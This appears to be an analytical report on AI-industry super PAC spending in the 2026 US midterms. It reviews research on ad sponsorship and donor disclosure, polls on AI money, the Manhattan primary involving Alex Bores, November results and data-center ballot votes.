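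### Ads from unfamiliar groups

Most voters know that a candidate's own ad is one-sided, and they allow for it. They can do the same with an interest group they recognize, but they have little basis for doing so with a new group that has a pleasant name. *Reading the Fine Print*, an article about issue ads, gives "Californians Against Higher Taxes" as an example of a name that suggests a grassroots campaign, and argues that groups choose such names to gain credibility. The AI networks' names work similarly, since "Jobs and Democracy" and "American Mission" don't indicate that the groups' donors care about AI.

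In one test, students and other adults watched an ad about two invented candidates. The closing line named the sponsor as either a candidate, the National Rifle Association, or an unfamiliar group. The ad was most persuasive when it named the unfamiliar group, largely because viewers found that sponsor more credible.

*Attacks without consequence?* (2015), by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, describes three experiments that varied only the sponsor of a negative ad. Candidates did better when a party ran the attack for them, and better still when an outside group did. Viewers thought worst of a candidate who sponsored the ad, according to Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*.

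Part of that advantage comes from avoiding blame, since voters punish candidates who attack their opponents. Jobs and Democracy spent most of its money supporting Alex Bores, and ads that praise a candidate cause less resentment. Being unfamiliar therefore probably helped Public First less than it helps a group that runs attack ads.

### Naming the donors

Revealing an unknown group's donors seems to make its ads less effective. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky showed participants an attack ad from such a group and varied how much they told them about the interests behind it. Participants who saw information about the donors supported the attacked candidate more. The size of the effect depended partly on how the information was presented.

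*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) compared an ad from an unknown group with the same ad from a candidate. The group's ad was more effective when viewers didn't know who its donors were, but the two were equally effective when they did. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones. If that holds for AI, Guardrails Alliance's lack of large corporate donors may not make its ads more persuasive than Public First's, even if it impresses journalists and activists.

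The two research teams then ran a larger test together, which found weaker effects. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, recruited 2,020 people online. Participants read about an invented state senate race, rated both candidates on a five-point scale, and watched a professionally made ad attacking one of them, Mike Erickson. They then rated the candidates again and chose one. The ad's disclaimer varied:

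- Some people saw no disclaimer, and others saw the standard one naming a group called USA Forward.
- In another version, the disclaimer added that USA Forward "does not disclose the identity of its donors."
- A fourth version named four top donors, two people and two companies, who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each.
- In a fifth, Erickson's opponent had paid for the ad.

Erickson's rating fell by more than one point in every version, and it fell least when his opponent had paid. Naming the top donors also reduced the fall, but not by enough to rule out chance. Telling participants that the group kept its donors secret did not weaken the ad. Only 16% of participants said they would vote for Erickson. That share was higher among those who saw the top donors than among those told that the donors were secret, but it was not significantly different from the share among those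 who saw the standard disclaimer.

The test could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers split the participants among seven versions, with about 290 people in each group. With support for Erickson around 16%, a comparison between two groups of that size will often miss a difference smaller than eight or nine percentage points. The ad also attacked Erickson's "special interests," which may have made viewers think about money in politics regardless of the disclaimer.

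In a policy brief on state disclosure laws, Lesenyie also found that disclosing only a group's uninformative name usually had the same effect as disclosing nothing. So the disclaimers that federal law already requires probably do little to warn people who see AI ads.

These experiments suggest that naming donors can remove some or all of the persuasive advantage that an unknown group's ads have over a candidate's own, but not that it makes the ads backfire. Public First's ads might become about as persuasive as the candidate's. That would be a real loss, but the ads would still be worth running.

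### Judging candidates by their backers

Voters may also hold a group's money against the candidate it helps. In an experiment with 504 people, an invented candidate in a state senate primary received a "C" for transparency because groups with anonymous donors supported her. People who saw that grade rated their likelihood of voting for her at roughly 46, compared with roughly 55 among people who saw only the candidates' ideology. Her opponent, who disclosed more than the law required, gained about four points.

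In a follow-up, 1,490 people chose between pairs of primary candidates whose policies and finances varied. They were about six percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who discouraged support from groups with anonymous donors than one who had such support. The preference held even when people disagreed with the candidate on immigration or sex education.

These results suggest a risk for candidates Public First supports in primaries, since most of its super PACs' money came from unnamed donors. But participants were explicitly told about the secrecy, either through a grade from nonpartisan experts or in a short profile. The admission of secrecy in the USA Forward ad was much easier to miss. Secrecy seems to hurt when someone draws attention to it, as a rival candidate or a newspaper might.

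Funding can matter less to voters when they know other things about a candidate. In an experiment with 390 people, half chose between candidates for governor using only details of their funding. They avoided candidates who relied heavily on one donor or had very large average donations. The other half also learned the candidates' party, ideology and experience, and those preferences mostly disappeared. Only a preference for money from within the state clearly remained. Party labels don't help voters choose in a primary, so funding may matter more there than in November. An attack on "out-of-state money" may also work better than one on AI money, and it would apply to both networks.

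Voters' reaction to the personal gifts from Anthropic's staff is hard to predict. *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Candidate Funding Sources and Voter Evaluations* reports two experiments in which people preferred a candidate who got most of his contributions from individuals to one who relied on interest groups. Bores could truthfully describe the gifts as contributions from individuals, but his opponents described them as Anthropic's money.

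### Polls on AI money and AI companies

In *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas*, Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) reported on a poll that Politico commissioned in April 2026 about the new industry super PACs. The polling firm, Public First, is separate from the super PAC network of the same name.

The poll asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates with different backers. They were much less likely to choose one whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules on AI and technology companies, according to Viral Trends Report's reprint of the article, *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). That is good news for Public First, but the matchups described the backers by what they wanted and didn't name any AI lab. Someone who likes a group seeking stricter rules might change their mind after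 learning that an AI company funds it.

Few people knew about the industry's spending. 9% had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. People most often guessed that the oil and gas industry was spending the most on the midterms. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told Politico that many people "don't judge it" until they realize where the money comes from.

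Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a harsher result in October. *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) compares AI money with money from AIPAC, which progressives often use as their example of a toxic donor. The headline finding is about AI money in general, so it does not show whether voters would excuse an AI company that asks for stricter rules.

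Other polls measure dislike of the technology or the companies. In March, NBC News found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A Heatmap News poll cited by Common Dreams found 71% opposed to data centers and 21% in favor, a 49-point swing from a year earlier, when opinion was almost evenly split. Anthropic plans to build data centers too, so some of this anger could extend to groups that take its money.

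The Institute for Family Studies, which has warned against preemption, found in its own survey that Americans disliked AI companies and were willing to vote against candidates over AI. Some respondents complained that the questions favored the industry.

That willingness looks less important because AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg reported on June 26, 2026. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, so the ranking could change quickly. Still, ranking AI against 38 other issues is closer to what people do when they vote than answering a survey about AI, which makes them think about AI.

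None of these results settles whether voters distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI. A voter could dislike AI companies as a group and still prefer the one that asks for regulation.

### Ads that leave out AI

The networks' election ads focused on subjects such as immigration and health care, Political Bytes reported in February, so most viewers had no reason to think about AI companies. Someone who saw the Jobs and Democracy ad praising Valerie Foushee for opposing Trump would not have connected it with AI safety. A viewer who distrusted that ad probably did so because of its claims about Trump.

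Suppose an ad wins over 4 of every 100 viewers who don't know who paid for it, and none of those who do. If 9% of viewers know, the ad still wins over about 3.6 of every 100 viewers. To cancel that gain, it would have to turn about 40% of the viewers who know the funder against the candidate. The 9% is the share of Americans who had heard of Leading the Future. The share who could name its donors, or Public First's, is probably smaller.

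An opponent can raise the share of viewers who learn who paid, as Nida Allam tried to do in her last ad. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat who wants AI regulation, told Politico that his party's best approach was "to make their spending an issue." If half of the viewers learned who paid, turning only about 4% of that half against the candidate would cancel the ad's gain.

An election ad that leaves out AI is less likely to make viewers wonder whether AI companies funded it, but Public First Action's public education campaigns have to mention AI. The Gottheimer ads asked for "AI safeguards," and the conservative project is entirely about AI. Anthropic's restriction therefore allows its money to pay for the messages most likely to make viewers wonder which companies funded them.

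People with strong opinions about AI may discount those messages less. The 390 people who chose between candidates for governor also voted on four invented ballot measures after reading who funded each side. Funding had almost no effect on their votes, apart from the preference for in-state money. Funding mattered somewhat more for a sewage bond, on which people probably had weaker opinions than on the minimum wage or marijuana. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's name may not change many minds about whether AI needs rules, but it could matter more for a technical question, such as who should certify the evaluators.

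### Legislators, journalists and allied groups

People who deal with Public First professionally are the most likely to know who funds it, since they read campaign filings and meet the group's staff. Their opinion also matters more, because part of the super PACs' purpose is to influence politicians.

A legislator who only wants Public First's ads does not need to trust its judgment, but doubts about its funder make its advice on bills less useful to her. Suppose she thinks a bill is equally likely to be good or bad. An independent group would endorse 80% of good bills and 20% of bad ones, so its endorsement raises her confidence in the bill from 50% to 80%. Now suppose Anthropic backs the bill, and she thinks there is an even chance that the group endorses whatever Anthropic backs. The same endorsement then raises her confidence only to 60%, even if the group is in fact independent.

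If the group opposes the bill instead, her confidence falls to 20%, the same as if she had never doubted the group, because a group that only followed Anthropic would not have opposed it. The percentages are invented, but they show why Public First's criticism of a bill Anthropic supports would be more useful to legislators than its praise.

Most of what is known about officials' reactions comes from public statements. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in the Manhattan primary, said that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies." Lasher supports strict AI rules himself, so he was rejecting the companies' influence, not Public First's policies.

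In March, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a pledge against AI money. According to Political Bytes, it was uncertain whether her call would spread, because moderate Democrats had been willing to accept contributions from technology companies. On October 1, Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged all Democrats to reject money from AI billionaires, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). He said progressives were having some success in making a leading AI super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC."

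Some Republicans also saw an advantage in opposing the money. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, criticized AI super PACs and "tech oligarch money" during his campaign for the state Senate. He won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. The criticism did not prevent him from winning, but his victory does not show that it won him votes.

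Refusing help from a super PAC is harder than refusing a donation, because the group can spend without the candidate's consent. When Leading the Future endorsed Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon, her office said she had not sought the endorsement and learned of it only when the group published it. One of the network's super PACs had disclosed $275,555 in spending for her. Soon after a reporter asked Leading the Future for comment, Hoyle and her office appeared to backtrack, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. She may have worried both about being linked to the group and about offending it.

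Allied groups have mostly directed their pressure at Leading the Future. In April, advocacy organizations wrote to a group of Democrats urging them to reject its support, Axios reported. Demand Progress, a progressive group, runs a tracker of Leading the Future's spending and had joined Brad Carson's other organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in a petition drive against preemption. Demand Progress seems to judge AI groups at least partly by the policies they want, though that partnership was not with Public First itself.

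A pledge against all "AI money" would rule out such judgments. A Democrat who kept it would have to refuse a $7,000 gift from a worried Anthropic researcher as well as help from Greg Brockman's super PAC.

News coverage continues to link Public First Action to Anthropic. The Texas Tribune introduced the group as a bipartisan nonprofit "backed by the AI giant Anthropic," then explained that it wanted stronger safeguards. Sledge's article on the midterms first described both networks' money as coming from the AI industry and explained their differences later. Readers who see only a headline may not learn that the two sides disagree.

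### Testing a lab's name

The ad experiments used invented candidates, and the 2016 test also used invented donors. A viewer could see that "MFG Corporation" had given USA Forward $2.7 million but could not guess what it wanted. Anthropic is a real company with an obvious stake in AI rules, so its name might have a larger effect than an invented one, in either direction. Some viewers may trust a company more when it asks for rules on itself, while others may suspect that the rules will hurt its competitors.

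A direct test would show people the same message in favor of AI regulation and vary only the funder: no named funder, Anthropic, OpenAI, a foundation, or a group of tech workers. It would measure both trust in the sponsor and support for the policy, since people might dislike the funder and still agree with the message. If about half the participants supported the policy, researchers would need roughly 1,570 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions.

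Another version could mention Anthropic and add that its gift cannot be used for election campaigning. If that made no difference to viewers, the restriction would have legal value but would do little for Public First's reputation. Testing legislative staff would be harder, because there are far fewer of them and many already know the groups. But researchers could give them the same policy memo, naming different funders, and ask whether they would recommend it to their legislator.

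## What happened in the races where the money was spent

The AI super PACs got few results for their money in 2026, at least in competitive races. Public First did better than Leading the Future in November, but mostly with Democrats, in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. More than a quarter of all the spending went into one House primary in Manhattan, where the pro-regulation side's candidate lost to a man with similar views on AI.

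### The New York primary

Alex Bores worked in the tech industry for nearly a decade before he won a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. In 2025 he steered the RAISE Act through the legislature. He then entered the Democratic primary to replace Representative Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th Congressional District, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win in November. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) described a call on November 16, 2025, telling him that Leading the Future had made him its main target. Three weeks later the group said it would spend at least $10 million to beat him.

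The ads had begun by February, according to Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities* (2026), which summarizes a CNN report. Bores had worked for Palantir and quit over its contracts with ICE. Jobs and Democracy defended him with the kind of ad it also ran for Valerie Foushee. NBC News quoted one such ad, in which the narrator said that the "right-wing billionaires" who "prop up ICE raids" thought they could buy the seat. The quoted lines did not mention AI, or that the best-known donor to the super PAC's network was an AI company.

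Leading the Future told voters that Anthropic had bought Bores. A week before the vote, Bores wrote that the attacks on him were "a credential." He compared himself to Franklin Roosevelt, who in 1936 welcomed the hatred of rich opponents. Bores argued that opposition from concentrated wealth is a sign that a candidate threatens it.

That is a good answer to the attack ads, but it doesn't address the charge about Anthropic. Bores's article never mentions the company or the super PACs supporting him, which ended up spending about twice as much as Leading the Future. If having rich opponents counts in his favor, voters could reasonably ask whether having rich supporters counts against him. A better reply would have been that he sponsored the RAISE Act before Public First existed.

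Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won the primary on June 23 with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, was a distant third. Rogelberg reported that Lasher used his victory speech to tell both AI companies he would take no cues from them, then promised much the same AI policy as Bores. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. According to Axios, he also supported a moratorium on building data centers, a policy neither network wants.

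Leading the Future spent about $8 million to keep a supporter of AI rules out of Congress, but another supporter won the seat. Public First's candidate lost and the winner owed the group nothing, though this was a smaller setback for its policy goals than it appears. Adam Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the network had wanted to be able to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion."

### Why the published totals for Bores differ

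The totals for this race range from under $10 million to $27 million, mostly because they have different dates or include different groups. The earliest comes from *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, a post that introduced Molly White's spending tracker shortly before the primary.

| Spent for Bores | Spent against Bores | Groups counted | Published | Source |
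|---|---|---|---|---|
| about $3.5 million | $6.3 million | Jobs and Democracy; Think Big | before the primary | *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch* |
| $19 million | $8 million | All pro-safety super PACs; Leading the Future | June 26 | Rogelberg |
| $21.3 million for and against | (included) | The two networks | October 29 | Sledge |
| about $15 million | over $8.1 million | Public First; Leading the Future | November 5 | Stan |

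The $4 million difference between Public First's $15 million and the $19 million total roughly matches what other groups would have added. Chris Larsen had pledged about $3.5 million to support Bores, and an Anthropic researcher gave $790,000 to Dream NYC. Rogelberg's headline figure of $27 million is the $19 million plus the $8 million.

Sledge's $21.3 million is harder to explain. It covers both networks, so it should equal the sum of Stan's two figures, which is about $23.1 million. Timing doesn't explain the gap, since Sledge was writing four months after the primary. He may have left out some costs that Stan's source included, or the groups may have amended their reports. His number is also close to the $21 million that a Leading the Future spokesperson said Anthropic's side had spent, but Sledge was counting the money spent against Bores as well.

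If the early figures are right, Jobs and Democracy spent more than $11 million of its $15 million in the last few weeks. If danieleth is also right that early money counts most in a primary, Public First spent most of its money when it would help least.

### Other reasons why Bores lost

Rogelberg reports that observers had expected Lasher to win. Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor, put $10 million behind him. Together with Leading the Future's spending, that brought the total for helping Lasher or hurting Bores to about $18 million, compared with $19 million from the super PACs for Bores. Outside spending therefore looks fairly even, whereas without Bloomberg's money, Bores's side appears to have outspent its opponents by more than two to one and still lost. These sums exclude what the campaigns raised themselves.

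The two men's records on AI also gave voters little reason to prefer one over the other. Both had put their names to the RAISE Act, so someone who cared about AI safety could vote for either, and someone who opposed AI rules had no obvious reason to prefer Lasher. Whatever the super PACs intended, most people must have chosen on other grounds.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Calvin also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate. Asked about the result, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "smart guardrails."

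Calvin campaigns for AI rules and wants the attacks to have failed. Still, Bores gained a lot of support while both networks were spending, so AI money quite possibly helped him on balance. The help could have come from the fame Leading the Future gave him, from the $19 million in friendly ads, or from both. Nobody can separate these effects using one race in which they happened together.

### Spending after the New York primary

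AI super PACs seem to have spent more than half of their money before the Manhattan primary on June 23, although the trackers don't count spending in exactly the same way. The super PACs had put $43.3 million into congressional races by June 22, according to OpenSecrets figures cited by Michigan Public. The total was $55.5 million by mid-August, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). It reached about $79 million by the election.

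Gage, using Transformer's tracker, reports that by November 6 the industry side had spent $27.9 million and groups that want more regulation had spent $44.4 million. The $44.4 million is the combined spending of Public First and its allies, plus Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Since late June, the tracker's total had risen by about $16 million for the pro-regulation groups and about $6 million for the industry side.

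*WIRED* had a higher estimate of Leading the Future's spending, about $10 million in the general election alone, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. The network's bank balance fits that estimate better. Its lead super PAC had about $31 million in Axios's July report and just over $20 million at the end, though it also had to pay staff and other costs. Under either estimate, the group that had frightened legislators in 2025 finished the election year with much of its money unspent.

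### The November results

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reported the next day that Republicans had lost at least seven of their Senate seats and that Kansas had elected a Democratic senator for the first time since 1932. By later counts, Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Estimates range from $3.2 million, in the federal filings that Gage used, to the $4.8 million that Stan reported. Some of this money went toward her primary runoff. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline."

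The table sorts the main candidates of both networks by party and leaves out the safe-seat incumbents Leading the Future supported. Most of the results come from Gage. She lists Jay Feely and Jimmy Gomez as targets of Guardrails Alliance, which chose them because they had accepted Leading the Future's help.

| Network and party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Jimmy Gomez (California) |
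| Leading the Future, Republicans | none | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), Jay Feely (Arizona) |
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | none |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

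Democrats won five of these six races and Republicans won one of nine. A candidate's party predicted the result far better than which network supported the candidate. Public First looks more successful than Leading the Future mainly because it supported more Democrats in close races. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat the Republican supported by Public First.

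Public First contributed very little even to the one Republican winner's victory. The network spent $263,000 on Pete Ricketts in his primary, but the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Public First has a stronger claim to have helped Manny Rutinel. It spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent he defeated, and Larsen's super PAC had put $977,000 into his primary, though a Democrat may not have needed that help in Colorado in 2026.

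Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance set out to punish candidates, and all of their targets lost, six for the first group and five for the second. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 losses involved ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the electoral wave.

Gomez is the only target whose defeat the wave can't explain, because he is a Democrat. His race is therefore more useful evidence than the other nine that AI money can hurt the candidate it supports. But it is one House seat in Los Angeles, and he could have lost for many local reasons.

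### Why safe seats raise a win rate

A small example shows how much Fairshake's "back the winners" strategy can flatter a win rate.

Suppose a network supports 50 candidates. Forty are incumbents in safe seats, who get $50,000 each, and 38 of them win. The other ten are in close races and get $1 million each, and three of them win. The network can advertise 41 wins out of 50, a rate of 82%. But it won only 30% of the close races, and $7.1 million of the $12 million it spent went to candidates who lost. A rival that supported only the ten candidates in close races and won six would look worse, with a rate of 60%, even though it won twice as many of the races where money could make a difference.

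A fairer test compares the wins with what forecasters expected before the money was spent. If the 40 incumbents each had a 95% chance of winning and the other ten each had a 50% chance, the network could have expected 43 winners (38 plus 5) without spending anything. It had 41, slightly fewer than expected.

White's *Election results* tallies wins and losses for crypto and AI groups that spent money in the primaries for 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of their $133.8 million was spent on the winning side. They were more likely to lose where they had spent a lot.

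Forecasts were also wrong in 2026. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, Yglesias (2026) reviewed the candidates he had asked his readers to fund, most of whom had won. He cautioned that the country had voted a little over four points more Democratic than public information suggested. Anyone who backed Democrats in close races would therefore have beaten the forecasts without special skill, while Republican backers would have fallen short. The same caution applies equally to Tomorrow Together's six wins and Leading the Future's losses.

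### Separating AI money from crypto money

Many headlines about the election combined AI and crypto spending. White's figure of $250 million includes about $170 million from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. This is in line with the $79 million figure that Stan took from the same tracker.

The combined figures for AI and crypto spending are misleading about where AI money went. On election night, White's tracker classed $92.4 million of the $112 million in general election spending, or 82%, as money for competitive races. Sledge's figure for AI super PACs alone was 5%, but that was a share of all their direct spending, including in the primaries. Most of the gap comes from crypto's spending on the Ohio Senate race.

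Crypto also accounts for most of the losses. The day after the election, White counted $74.7 million from crypto and AI on the losing side of competitive races. The AI sums in her list add up to about $7 million, less than a tenth of the total. The largest was for Graham. Almost $1 million of the $7 million was Public First's own primary spending on Rhett Marques, and about $2 million came from Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that supported losing Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas.

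The AI and crypto industries both had their first bad results in the Illinois primaries in March, where they "spent big and lost often," Fortune (2026) reported. Think Big had spent more than $1 million each on Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, two former members of Congress trying to return. The crypto industry had the most expensive loss, spending $10.3 million in a failed attempt to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic nomination for the Senate.

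It is fair to say that Leading the Future lost nearly all the close races it spent money on, but not that AI companies wasted a quarter of a billion dollars.

### The votes on data centers

Voters were much clearer about data centers than about candidates. They went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating limits on large data centers whose owners want tax breaks (Merchant, 2026, *A generative election*).

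Measures like these tend to reach the ballot in places where people are already angry about a project, so the whole country would probably not vote 40 to 1. The votes are also weak evidence of how people feel about the safety tests for frontier models that Public First campaigns for. People may oppose a nearby data center because of water and electricity bills.

Neither of the two industry-funded networks campaigns for a halt to data centers, yet Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran ads against tech companies or data centers, according to one analysis that Merchant cites. The issue spread without either network's help, which weakens the argument that the two networks could keep unwelcome policies out of politics.

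Some people have also cited a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more people named other factors, including corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. They call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, even though they work at the Center for AI Safety, which would presumably like AI to have mattered. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

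### How each side read the results

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," and Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." Leading the Future did suffer a real setback, but it is not clear that Public First caused it. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together chose to target most of the industry-friendly candidates who lost. Public First's own plan was to build support for AI rules in both parties, but four of its five Republicans in the table above lost, so the House Republicans who remain in office have no particular reason to think its help is worth having.

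Leading the Future said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares." A group with few victories would be expected to say this, but the network also has $20 million and no election for two years, so it can wait.

In October, before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported. Altman had reasons to distance himself from the spending, because his company's president and some of its staff were funding opposite sides. But he also had more to gain from its success than most people who called it a failure, so his remark is stronger evidence than theirs. By then Leading the Future was mostly supporting candidates who were going to win anyway, which is consistent with what he said.

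### What the races say about the counterweight argument

Bores set out a test of the counterweight argument in June. He wrote that if the attacks on him succeeded, "a chilling effect" would spread to every statehouse and congressional office, but if he won, others would see that a candidate could survive such attacks. He also wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI.

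Bores lost, but his defeat did not visibly deter other politicians from supporting AI regulation. Lasher promised similar rules the same night, Doug Fiefia had won in Utah despite criticizing AI super PACs, and by autumn it was normal for Democrats to attack the industry. Some legislators may have quietly dropped bills after seeing what happened to Bores, and nobody would know. But enough politicians were speaking up that the threat of super PAC spending can't have been working well.

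It is hard to tell what weakened the threat of Leading the Future's attacks. Public First's supporters can say that the $15 million spent for Bores proved that targets would have help. But public anger about data centers would have had the same effect, and so would Leading the Future's decision to stop making large attacks. Separating these explanations would require comparing candidates who were attacked and defended with candidates who were attacked and left undefended. Leading the Future ran only one attack on this scale, so there is nobody to compare Bores with.

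The November results provide almost no evidence of whether Public First's money can protect candidates who favor AI rules from Leading the Future. Leading the Future spent its general election money mainly on supporting allied candidates, and few candidates who favored AI rules needed protection from it. Public First's wins are evidence about whether its money can elect allies, but the electoral wave makes that hard to judge too.

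The results gave less support to the claim that only people from the AI companies could pay for a response. All the candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted lost. The two groups had no corporate money from a lab and spent much less than Public First spent on Bores. Anyone making the case for Anthropic's money in 2028 will have to explain what it would add to these groups' money.

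### Legislation and the next elections

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so the effect on legislation can only be forecast for now. Hashim, whose forecast is the most optimistic, expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of the year, with tough safety standards, narrower preemption, and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. When he wrote, Democrats looked likely to have as many as 56 senators, in which case they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require. He also thinks members of Congress will fear the industry's super PACs less after South Carolina.

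President Trump would still have to sign the bill. Hashim thinks this is more likely than it was before the election but far from certain. Smith (2026) is more cautious in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* and expects the patchwork of state laws to survive even if Congress agrees on a federal standard.

If Hashim is right, the law would be closer to what Anthropic proposed in June than to the weaker draft it circulated in October. That would be good for Public First's cause, but its election money would have contributed only a little. Democrats may hold as many as 261 House seats, 43 more than they need for a majority, and AI money played a part in only a handful of the close races. Kovacevich said in June that a Democratic Congress would probably pass AI rules anyway. The networks' money is more likely to affect details of the bill, such as how much preemption it contains, where a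 few members who are grateful for the networks' support or worried about their opposition can make a difference.

Both networks say they will return in 2028. Kovacevich doubts that they will fight over a single candidate again as they did in Manhattan, though Leading the Future has enough money left for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.
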